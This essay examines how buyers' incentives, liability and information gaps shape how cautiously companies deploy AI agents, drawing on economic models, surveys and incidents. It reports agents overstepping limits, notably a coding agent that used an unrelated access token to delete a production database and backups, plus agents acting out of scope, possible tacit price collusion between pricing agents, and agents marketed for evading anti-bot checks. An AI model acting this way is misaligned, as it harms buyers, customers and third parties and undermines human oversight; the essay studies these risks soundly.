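# How commercial buyers' incentives affect the caution with which AI agents are deployed

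## What buyers want from AI agents and who bears the harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools, with limited human direction. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can also look up the order, check it against the policy and send the money. There is no settled boundary between agents and other AI systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent products. To count as an agent, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with loosely worded instructions.

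Companies buy agents for the return on investment (ROI), which is the gain from a purchase minus its cost, divided by its cost. Much of the gain they hope for comes from paying for less labour. Seeking a higher ROI could make a company careful, because an agent's failures cost it money, but it could also make the company careless, because most ways of preventing those failures cost money too.

### The parties

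An online retailer might put an agent in charge of refunds. A model provider trained the AI model, and an agent vendor built a product around it and sold it. Sometimes one company does both, and "vendor" covers either. The retailer is the buyer because it pays for the agent and deploys it. Anyone else the agent can harm is a third party, including the retailer's own customers, who have no say in how the retailer sets up the agent.

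*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an accident in April 2026 that involved all of these parties. Jeremy Crane, who runs PocketOS, a software platform for car rental companies, gave a routine task to a coding agent from Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held PocketOS's production database, which also deleted the backups. Thirty hours later, Crane was still restoring service. Anthropic was the model provider, Cursor the agent vendor and PocketOS the buyer. The rental companies lost service even though they had not bought an agent.

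No single party fully controls an AI agent built on a business platform. Staufer and colleagues call it a joint product, in which the platform company cannot foresee every use and the buyer cannot inspect the model. Seven of the 13 business platforms in their index offered options for setting up guardrails but documented no sandboxing or other containment. On those platforms, how cautiously an agent is deployed depends heavily on the buyer.

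### What caution costs

A safety margin is the extra testing, human review, restrictions or backups that a company keeps beyond what normal operation needs. The refund agent's safety margin has half a dozen parts, and the retailer pays for all of them.

The first precaution is to narrow the agent's permissions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. It also recommends enforcing that limit in software, since a model may not follow a written instruction. The retailer might allow the agent only to read orders and refund up to $100 to the original card. Setting up these limits takes engineering time, and a clerk still has to handle every larger claim.

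Human approval is probably the most expensive precaution. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person must approve, check or take over, and it ranges from a clerk approving every action to a clerk looking at the records afterwards. Suppose the retailer gets 10,000 claims a month and a clerk needs three minutes for each. Full approval then takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs, which may be most of the work the agent was supposed to save. The clerk could spend twenty seconds on each claim instead, but would then probably catch few mistakes. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, since rare overrulings or very quick reviews can mean rubber-stamping. It also accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*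 (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Paul Fipps, an executive at the software vendor ServiceNow, goes further and thinks some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check.

Testing an AI agent costs money because its success in easy cases shows little about how it will handle harder ones. A refund agent can find the order, check the policy and prepare the payment perfectly in a demonstration. Gibson (2026), in *Before an AI agent gets authority, make it pass a failure test*, asks what happens when the customer submits the same request twice, when the order system is down, or when an incoming email contains instructions for the agent. Someone has to devise and build these cases, then run each one many times, because an agent can respond differently to the same input.

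A staged rollout, in which the agent starts with perhaps a twentieth of the claims, postpones most of the savings. Storing logs costs little, but reviewing them is expensive. Being able to stop the agent also costs money, because it's worth little unless someone at the retailer can still process refunds by hand. Companies do use this option. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its service agent in 2026 after a typo in an email made a subscription look more than twice as expensive and the agent confirmed the wrong price. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four ran autonomously without one.

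One of IMDA's case studies describes a company weighing these concerns against each other. Dayos, which sells automation software, put its own agent in charge of internal IT requests and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before deploying the agent, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
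|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act with no engineer involved; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to data mappings, failed connections | Diagnose and propose; an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, production deployments | Nothing |

The scheme looks sensible, but none of its three questions is about who would bear the harm from an error. That matters a lot for refunds, but hardly at all for internal IT requests, where Dayos itself would bear the harm from most errors.

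### Who loses when the refund agent fails

When an agent pays out too much, the buyer loses the money. Its borne share, the fraction of the total loss that the buyer itself pays, is close to one, so it has a strong reason to fix the fault once it notices. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a customer who talked a service agent into a refund against company policy and then left a glowing public review. The agent then began granting refunds more freely. Amla doesn't name the company involved, and Kyndryl sells help with such problems.

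An error can also leave the customer with the loss. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy tickets immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow that, and it refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The chatbot only gave information, so it was not an agent in the sense used here, but a loss caused by an agent would fall on the customer in the same way. Moffatt bore the loss for fifteen months, from his first application to the order, and recovered it only because he brought a claim. Most people probably wouldn't do that over a few hundred dollars.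 If one in ten misled customers brought a claim, the airline would bear roughly a tenth of the harm.

If a retailer's AI agent exposes customers' personal details and thieves use them a year later, the victims may never learn where the thieves got them. This is third-party harm, meaning loss that falls on people other than the agent's buyer and vendor, and the retailer may bear very little of it.

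### Two predictions about the market

The best-known case for optimism comes from Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told a Stanford audience that companies are risk-averse and don't want unpredictable models, so "it's actually really good for business to be safe" (McDowell, 2026). Her brother Dario, the chief executive, made the same point in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025): "Businesses value trust and reliability." He contrasted this with consumer products funded by advertising, whose vendors gain by making them addictive.

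Kahn found some support for this among buyers. A manager at Salesforce told him that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. But Kahn also concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, particularly in coding. Anthropic's sales are therefore weak evidence that buyers will pay for safety itself. Its executives also have an obvious interest in believing that buyers will.

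Both Amodeis qualify the view. Daniela Amodei said in the same interview that safety and sales had aligned completely until recently, and that the tension now is about timing, because customers wanted a new model that Anthropic was holding back over its potential for cyberattacks. In 2024 Dario Amodei compared the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, he believes the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones.

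The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of the potential harm from AI falls on third parties. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Liability might correct the problem, but responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and it is unclear how well existing law will handle that.

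Bengio and colleagues write mainly about the companies that develop AI. Their argument about third parties also applies to the retailer. Their argument about competition has to be adapted, because the retailer competes on prices and service and is under pressure to cut its clerks' hours before its rivals do. There is also less evidence than the confident wording might suggest. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) bases its case for underinvestment heavily on economic theory and acknowledges that empirical evidence is scarce.

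Both predictions can be right about the same agent. The retailer will work hard to stop the agent overpaying, but much less hard to stop a leak that nobody can trace. How far the optimistic view holds depends on the share of the harm that buyers bear and on whether they can tell a safe product from a risky one. There is some reason to doubt that they can, since Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety entries on business agents. Large buyers can ask the vendor privately, but small ones mostly have to guess.

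### Reliability for the buyer and safety for everyone else

An agent that is reliable for its buyer can be unsafe for third parties, though the two are easily confused in the optimistic argument. An agent that rejects every doubtful claim, including the valid ones, may look excellent in the retailer's accounts. IMDA mentions a more troubling possibility. Pricing agents at competing companies could observe one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Each agent would be working well for its buyer, but shoppers would pay more. Sometimes the harm to others is close to being a selling point. Staufer and colleagues note that Browser Use markets its web agent partly on its ability to get past websites' anti-bot systems.

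### Slower adoption, safer adoption, safer products

The claim that buyers will make AI safer can mean at least three things. One is slower adoption, where the retailer delays buying an agent or uses it for fewer claims. Another is safer adoption, where the retailer buys the agent now but caps the refunds and keeps the clerks. The third is safer products, where the vendor changes the agent so that it fails less often or has stricter default settings. Safer products also protect the customers of retailers that never asked for the changes.

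These outcomes don't always change together. A retailer that waits a year and then switches the agent on with no limits has adopted slowly and unsafely. A safer product can speed up adoption but also weaken the buyer's own precautions, since people tend to over-trust an automated system that has worked well so far. Much of the evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a vendor-commissioned survey in which 74% of companies had shut down or rolled back a customer service agent. This suggests buyers react to failure, but it doesn't show whether any agents they redeployed were safer.

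### Why evidence from trucks, aircraft and insurance helps

There is little direct evidence on agents. Of the 30 products in the index, 24 were released or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025, and a company whose agent fails quietly has little reason to publish the fact. Transport companies have been buying both safety equipment and automation for much longer, and crash statistics and official investigations record their failures. AI safety researchers already draw on this record. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the harm that rivalry and time pressure can cause. Insurers are also useful to study because they put a price on other companies' failures and can decline to cover them.

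The comparison has one large weakness, because a trucking fleet that buys a driver assistance system, which warns a human driver or briefly brakes or steers for them, is adding a cost to prevent losses. If the fleet doesn't buy the system, its costs and crashes stay the same. The retailer's agent, by contrast, cuts labour costs from the first month and may add losses later. To be cautious, the retailer has to keep paying some of the wages that the agent was bought to eliminate, and a manager under pressure to show a return will see those wages as savings not yet collected. So even if fleets reliably pay for safety equipment that saves them money, it doesn't follow that buyers of agents will keep their clerks. The driverless truck is a closer match because it removes both the driver's wage and the driver's attention.

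## Economic models of safety spending by vendors and buyers

### When human review pays for the buyer

The retailer from the previous section has to decide whether a clerk should check each refund before the money goes out. Let p be the agent's error rate and L the total loss from one error, whoever suffers it. The retailer's borne share is s, so without review it expects to lose p × s × L on each refund. A clerk catches a share c of the errors, which cuts the retailer's expected loss to p × (1 − c) × s × L, but each review costs r. Comparing the two, the retailer saves money by keeping the clerk only if

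p × c × s × L > r

Society bears the whole loss, so its s is one, and a review is worthwhile when p × c × L exceeds r. If the retailer bears a small enough share of the loss, it will drop reviews that are worth more to society than they cost.

Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, the clerk catches 80% of the mistakes, and each mistake causes a total loss of $400. Each review takes the clerk three minutes, which costs $2 at $40 an hour. Review prevents an average of $3.20 of loss per refund, so its total benefit exceeds its cost. But if the retailer bears only $100 of each loss and its customers bear the rest, review saves the retailer only $0.80 per refund, and the retailer will drop it. Over 10,000 refunds a month, the retailer would save $20,000 in wages and lose an extra $8,000 to errors, while its customers would lose an extra $24,000. This example illustrates the concern about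 third-party harm in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The retailer's choice changes once it bears more than $250 of each $400 loss. Court rulings and insurance premiums can raise its share. A liability cap in the vendor's contract also makes the retailer bear more of the loss, though it gives the vendor less reason to be careful.

Review can be partial, although the rule makes it look like an all-or-nothing choice. The retailer could review only the larger refunds, where L is higher, or have the clerk spend less time on each one. A twenty-second look costs about 22 cents, and at that price the retailer bearing $100 would keep review even if the clerk caught only a quarter of the errors. So a buyer that bears a small share of the loss may well keep a human in the process but get little safety from it.

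### Losses larger than the buyer can pay

Better agents might make this problem matter less. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, review would prevent only $0.32 of ordinary loss per refund, so even a retailer that bore all of that loss would be right to stop paying a clerk to review refunds.

But suppose each task also carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a $50 million loss, perhaps because the agent exposes every customer's bank details. That adds $5 to the expected loss per task. If the clerk catches 80% of these failures too, review is now worth $4.32 to society, more than when the agent made ten times as many ordinary mistakes.

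A retailer that can lose at most $5 million will value it much less. Preventing the disaster is worth $0.40 per refund to this retailer, and even if it bears all the ordinary losses, the total is $0.72, well short of the $2 cost. Experience is unlikely to change its mind, because at 120,000 refunds a year it would have a disaster about once every eighty years on average, although a thousand such retailers would together have about twelve a year.

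The 80% figure is probably too high, because a clerk who reviews refunds one at a time might never notice a data leak. Restricting what the agent can access would probably help more, but the retailer would undervalue that precaution for the same reason.

Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court orders "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that an injurer with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, puts the problem compactly. If x is spending on care, p(x) the resulting chance of an accident and h the harm, society wants to minimise x + p(x) × h. An injurer with assets y minimises

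x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. When y is less than h, the injurer takes too little care, and the less it owns, the less care it takes. It will also engage in risky activities that it ought to avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. For the retailer, the equivalent might be giving the agent access to the bank details in the first place.

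When care costs money, however, each dollar the injurer spends on it is a dollar its victims can't collect. Care is therefore effectively cheaper for an injurer that expects to lose everything if an accident happens, and in theory such an injurer could take too much care. Shavell notes that this matters less when accidents are unlikely, and at a probability of one in ten million it hardly matters.

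A company's incentive to take care depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that negligence gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees them from liability completely. In the refund example, strict liability makes review worthwhile for a retailer with more than $21 million to lose. Negligence lowers that threshold to $16 million, provided that courts regard skipping review as careless. Review is not worthwhile for the retailer with $5 million under either rule.

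A government could instead bar companies with too few assets from the activity. Shavell finds that the best minimum asset requirement is below the full potential harm, because a higher one would exclude some companies whose activity is worth its risks. Compulsory insurance can also help, because the company pays for more of the expected harm through its premiums. A large company may still lack good incentives, because it can shield assets from liability, for example by running the agent through a subsidiary that owns very little.

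*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this branch of economics to the whole supply chain and concludes that any party without exposure to liability will tend to underinvest in prevention. For instance, a supervisor who approves an agent's last step may face liability, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error does not.

### How a provider and its buyers divide the cost of safety

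So far the error rate has been fixed, but vendors and buyers can both pay to lower it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much each will spend when one model provider serves several competing companies. Its running example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The paper covers language models in general, so it applies to agents only by extension.

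Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each buyer negotiates a fee with the provider, one on one.
3. Each buyer decides how much further safety training to pay for itself.
4. The buyers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the last step first and works backwards.

Tsoy measures safety training in data points. A buyer's cost for each unit it produces is

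a + b / N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

In this formula, n is the amount of training data from the provider and k is the amount from the buyer. The cost that would remain with perfect training is a, while b scales the avoidable accident costs and β sets how fast they fall as training increases. Tsoy takes the shape of this curve from research on how models' errors shrink with more data. If β is one half, four times as much effective data halves the avoidable cost. The exponent ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it fits any single buyer's work less well. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's data points help a buyer as much as 100 of its own, but the provider's data helps every buyer.

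Each buyer has a target for N and tops up whatever the provider has done. If the target is 1,000, the buyer adds 600 when the provider's training is worth 400, but only 300 when it is worth 700. The provider raises the total only by exceeding the target, and buyers then spend nothing on safety themselves.

The parameter b includes only the accident costs that reach the buyer, through penalties or a damaged reputation, so it depends on the share of accident costs that the buyer bears. If β is one, halving b lowers the buyer's target by about 30%.

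In Tsoy's model, the provider loses nothing when an accident happens, but it invests in safety because buyers will pay more for a safer model. It pays for the training before negotiations begin, however, and then has to share the benefit with buyers. Suppose that each buyer pays a flat subscription, the two sides split the surplus equally, and ρ is one half. As long as buyers are still topping up, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider does only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The buyers would all gain by paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately and so cannot arrange this. The provider invests even less if it charges by the amount of text the model processes, because such fees discourage use and leave a smaller surplus to share.

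While buyers are topping up the provider's safety work, their target determines the total, however little the provider does, so safety doesn't fall to a quarter. The provider's underinvestment does waste money, because every buyer separately pays for training that the provider could have done once for all of them.

Buyers, by contrast, aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A buyer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, but across the industry the rivals' losses mostly offset that gain. For five buyers whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), with β again at one, the formulas put each buyer's target about 50% above the level that maximises industry profit.

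That isn't necessarily too much safety for everyone else. In the same example, the target is about 3% below the level that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare, the sum of consumers' benefit from the products and the companies' profits. When competition is fierce enough, buyers exceed that level too.

Yet stronger competition can reduce total safety spending. With more rivals in a market of the same size, each buyer sells less and so gains less from lowering its cost per sale. In this example, increasing the number of buyers from two to ten cuts each buyer's target by about a third. The decline eventually reverses because the provider earns something from every buyer and, with enough of them, will train beyond the target on its own.

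Some of these results depend heavily on who pays for accidents. Tsoy assumes that only buyers do, then checks in an appendix what happens if the provider shares the liability. Shifting part of the existing liability from buyers to the provider leaves safety unchanged, because the provider charges higher fees. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits, and safety spending may fall with them.

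The main welfare measure also leaves out direct harm to consumers, a serious omission for anyone worried about third parties. Including it doesn't always raise the ideal level of safety spending, because safer models lower companies' costs, so companies produce more, and some accidents happen however good the training is. Catastrophic risk is missing altogether. The cost curve describes frequent, modest errors that decline smoothly with training, and doesn't account for the $50 million loss or a buyer that can't pay.

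Two other assumptions fit agents poorly. Tsoy assumes that the AI model lowers buyers' costs so slightly that a rival without it can stay in business, whereas many companies hope that agents will replace much of their labour. Tsoy also treats safety spending as a one-off cost that buyers can spread over all their sales, so companies in a bigger market invest more. But a clerk's review costs $2 per refund, and the number of refunds doesn't affect whether review is worthwhile, because the costs and benefits grow together. Tsoy's encouraging result about competing buyers is therefore more relevant to testing an agent or limiting its permissions than to keeping people in the process.

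### How a weak safety rule can backfire

If buyers and vendors spend too little on safety, a regulator could require a minimum. In Tsoy's model this never reduces safety, although a very strict minimum might deter companies from using the AI model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds, however, that weak regulation can reduce safety.

The model has a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The specialist could be an agent vendor, or a buyer that customises its own agent. They first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then invests in safety, and the specialist adds to it. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, while each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

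In the simplest case, revenue equals the safety level and each company's cost is the square of its contribution. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 without regulation and the product reaches 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can then contribute nothing, and the specialist will supply the full 0.49 because it still makes a tiny profit. Without the rule, the specialist would add only its usual 0.25 if the developer contributed nothing, and the developer would lose revenue.

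The table works through the same equations for several rules, keeping the equal split.

| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, for any split of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule for the specialist reduces safety. They also show that rules for both companies can make both better off, as in the last row. The companies would like to promise each other this much safety without a regulator, but once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it promised.

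In Tsoy's model, unlike in Laufer and colleagues' model, a required minimum at or below the buyers' target has no effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified cost function and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly, but most of it seems to come from how buyers respond to the provider. Tsoy's buyers top up to the same target with or without a rule, so a weak rule gives the provider no new way to shift work onto them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds a fixed amount unless a rule forces it to add more.

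The timing of the deal also matters. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after training, so if it skimps on safety, buyers have to spend more themselves and will pay it less. Laufer and colleagues' developer secures its share of the revenue before deciding how much to spend on safety. An annual subscription is probably closer to Tsoy's arrangement, and a revenue-sharing deal signed before the product exists is probably closer to Laufer and colleagues'. Neither paper uses data from actual contracts, so it's hard to say how often a weak rule would backfire in practice.

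### Agents whose work is costly to check

The review rule treated the cost of checking as a constant $2. For many tasks it would be far higher, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this cost will be the main limit on the safe use of agents. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) More computing power and better data keep lowering the cost of having an agent do a task. The cost of checking the result depends on people:

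cost of checking = wage × time until errors show / reviewer's experience

A fault in a program may show up within milliseconds, while a bad venture investment can take years to become apparent. Someone has to answer for the outcome in the meantime, so the cost of review can be very high even if it takes only an hour.

In a model by Catalini and colleagues, a company automates a task when an agent costs less than a worker, and checks the agent's work when checking costs less than the most it will pay for safety on that task. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and the paper calls these the Runaway Risk Zone. Deploying an unchecked agent there can be rational for the company, which keeps the gains and passes much of the risk to others. In the simplest version of the model, doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply, until they can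 do them all, but doesn't change the share that people can afford to check.

The verification budget plays the same role as p × c × s × L in the review rule. It is high where failure costs companies a lot, so Catalini and colleagues expect expert reviewers to concentrate in fields such as health care, finance and defence. Where harm is diffuse or enforcement is weak, the budget falls so low that agents work without expert oversight, though stronger liability raises it again.

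The model also includes a cost of dropping review that the simple rule leaves out. People learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work. The retailer's clerks recognise a suspicious claim because they have processed thousands of ordinary ones. In the model, if agents take over half of that work and no other training replaces it, reviewers' experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. A retailer that lets its clerks go because review costs $2 may have to pay $4 for it when it wants them back.

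A company could instead use another AI system as the reviewer. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots, so that the company checks more work while the same errors get through. That's plausible, but they assume the problem is severe and don't measure it, and the value of an AI reviewer depends heavily on how severe it is. For the earlier agent with a 1% error rate, an AI reviewer that costs five cents and catches half of the errors would leave society $1.95 better off per refund, compared with $1.20 for the clerk. Even the retailer that bears only $100 of each loss would pay for it. But if the AI reviewer misses exactly those rare failures that cost $50 million, $5 of expected loss per refund remains, and the retailer may think it has dealt with the problem.

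Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that not all work is hard to check. A mathematical proof can be much easier to check than to find, and ordinary software can compare a refund with the price the customer paid. Their argument is strongest for tasks such as corporate strategy, where an agent can produce good quarterly figures for years before anyone discovers the damage. Their framework is theoretical, and they do not estimate how much work falls into the risk zone today. Better monitoring tools could shrink that zone by revealing errors sooner.

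### When buyers cannot see how safe an agent is

The calculations above assume that the buyer knows the agent's error rate. Suppose the retailer can't tell a safe agent from a risky one. The safe agent would save the retailer $0.60 per refund and cost the vendor $0.40 more to provide, so both would gain if the retailer paid $0.50 extra. But every vendor says its agent is safe. If the retailer believes that half of them are telling the truth, it will pay at most $0.30 extra. An honest vendor would then lose $0.10 on every refund, so it cuts the safety work or leaves the market. With fewer safe agents on sale, the retailer's offer drops further. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

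In theory, vendors of safe agents can distinguish themselves by proving their agents' quality, and buyers will then assume the worst about any vendor that offers no proof. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) explains that this often fails in practice because sellers publish only the flattering results or make the information too complicated to use.

They also ran an experiment in which participants, over ten rounds, could do a task themselves, such as spotting a fake hotel review, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. With no information about quality, people delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid the lemons, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Even with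 full information, people were still too wary. They delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything.

These were individuals making small decisions, and a bad choice could harm only the person making it. A company can run a trial before it buys. At 10,000 refunds a month, a trial would reveal a 1% error rate within days if someone checked the results, but no affordable trial would reveal a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster. For such risks, buyers have to rely on the vendor's evidence or reputation.

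Reputation is a weak guide if buyers can't tell vendors apart. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that customers can observe the reputation of an industry or company more easily than the quality of a single product. A careless vendor can then benefit from its competitors' higher standards, which gives every vendor less reason to pay for high standards of its own. The problem may be worse for business customers than for consumers, because a company that deploys AI widely can face consequences that are hard to foresee.

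Better information would let careful vendors charge for safety, but only for the part that protects the buyer. The retailer that bore $100 of each $400 loss knew the error rate exactly and still dropped review. If a vendor could prove that its agent prevented those losses, the retailer would pay at most a quarter of the improvement's total value.

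## Surveys and studies of how companies deploy agents

The economic models predict that a buyer will limit an agent when its failures cost the buyer enough, and will relax the limits as the agent gets more reliable or when other people bear the losses. Surveys of managers can test a little of this. They show how often companies scale back their use of agents, but give less evidence about why. Studies of working agents show the limits themselves more clearly.

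### Pulling back over cost or over risk

In spring 2026 the consultancy KPMG asked 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries whether they had questioned, delayed or scaled back AI agents "because the expected costs began to outweigh the value generated". All worked at companies with revenue of at least $50 million. According to KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 24% had narrowed a deployment, another 25% had delayed or paused one, and another 22% had questioned the decision but changed nothing. KPMG sells advice on deploying AI, so it has some interest in finding that companies struggle with it.

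The half of large companies that reported pulling back were asked only about cost, so their answers don't show whether they were being cautious. A manager who narrowed a rollout after an agent deleted some records could have said yes, counting the repairs as a cost, and so could a manager whose computing bill had doubled. KPMG's discussion is mostly about computing bills. A company that paused because of those bills will probably resume when models get cheaper, whether or not the models are safer. Cutting costs could also make an agent more dangerous, if the manager saves money by removing the clerk who reviews the refunds it issues.

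Only 7% of the leaders placed their company at the stage KPMG calls "established ROI". Respondents picked the one stage out of six that best described their use of AI as a whole, and 76% said AI was delivering meaningful business value, so the other 93% aren't necessarily losing money. But few companies seem able to point to a proven return, and the share greatly concerned about showing value to investors or the board rose from 19% to 24% in one quarter. Concern about data security, privacy and risk was more common, at 33%, but hadn't changed.

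Surveys of security staff give a different impression. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence, which sells security for AI agents. The respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, mostly headquartered in North America, according to TechInformed. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) gives more of the results. Apono, which sells access-control software, published a survey of 250 senior cybersecurity professionals from December 2025, which SecurityBrief UK and 24x7 covered. In these surveys, the share of companies that have held agents back ranges from 2.5% to 98%, depending on the question.

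| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, in KPMG's global report | Senior leaders | Narrowed, delayed or paused agents because costs outweighed value | 49% |
| EMA, in SecureWorld | IT and security leaders | A security or governance review delayed or stopped a deployment | 68% |
| EMA, in SecureWorld | IT and security leaders | Paused deployment over risk or governance | 2.5% |
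| Apono, in 24x7 | Cybersecurity professionals | Security and data concerns slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced scope | 98% |

Apono's figure is the least useful because it combines three responses of very different strength and comes from people whose job is to raise security concerns. EMA's two figures are probably consistent with each other. Most of the companies had held up at least one agent at some point, while only about five of the 202 had paused deployment altogether. Who Gives A Crap, which suspended its service agent over a wrong price, would fit the first description better.

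Risk does cause some pullbacks, but it's hard to say how many because KPMG didn't list risk as a possible reason in its question. When EMA asked why pilots had stalled, the most common answer, given by 48.5%, was security risk. But 91% of EMA's respondents worked in technology functions, and they may know less about the budget than the senior leaders KPMG surveyed.

### What the security reviews leave in place

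Companies don't always keep tight control of the agents they deploy, even though two-thirds have had a review delay or stop one. In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (2026) reports that 65% of respondents to the same EMA survey said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. For 29% of all respondents, this had a measurable impact on the organisation, while about 36% had caught the problem before it did material harm. EMA didn't separate small impacts from serious ones, so the 29% could include anything from an hour's disruption to a large leak of customer data.

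Most of these companies hadn't taken the first precaution in the refund example, which was to give the agent narrow permissions. Only 33% gave new agents just the access their task required, yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, so that confidence is poor evidence of caution. Who approves deployments may partly explain this. SecureWorld reports that the chief information or technology officer approves them at 54.5% of the organisations, and the head of security at only 15.8%. A technology chief who has promised the board a working agent has less reason than a head of security to delay it.

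Even cancelling an agent doesn't always remove the risk. About 30% of EMA's respondents said that their company had paused indefinitely or abandoned most of the pilots that never reached production, and many companies left those agents' credentials working. An abandoned pilot would count as a pullback in a survey, but an attacker could still use its access. Some companies also don't know how many agents they are running. PPC Land (2026) repeats an account from the software company Dataiku of an audit that found more than 400 agents at a client whose chief information officer expected about 40.

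Deloitte, another consultancy that sells AI services, surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries for a report it published in January 2026. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents, by which Deloitte means things like clear rules on which decisions need human approval, real-time monitoring and a full record of what each agent did. The rest don't necessarily let agents run uncontrolled, since a company could have good approval rules but poor records. In a March 2026 Ponemon Institute survey that asked a less demanding question, 43% said their organisation lacked proper risk and security controls for agents, ASIS International reports. Meanwhile, 74% of Deloitte's respondents expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027.

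### What companies say about human oversight

Every quarter, KPMG also surveys American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion about how they limit their agents. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) found that 63% did not let agents access sensitive data without human oversight in the third quarter of 2025, up from 45% a quarter earlier. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) reports a figure of 60% at the end of the year.

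Another answer describes an approach in which a person "validates outputs but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". The share of the companies that chose it rose from 25% in mid-2025 to 42% a quarter later. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026) reports a share of 57%, and its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026* (2026) reports 52%.

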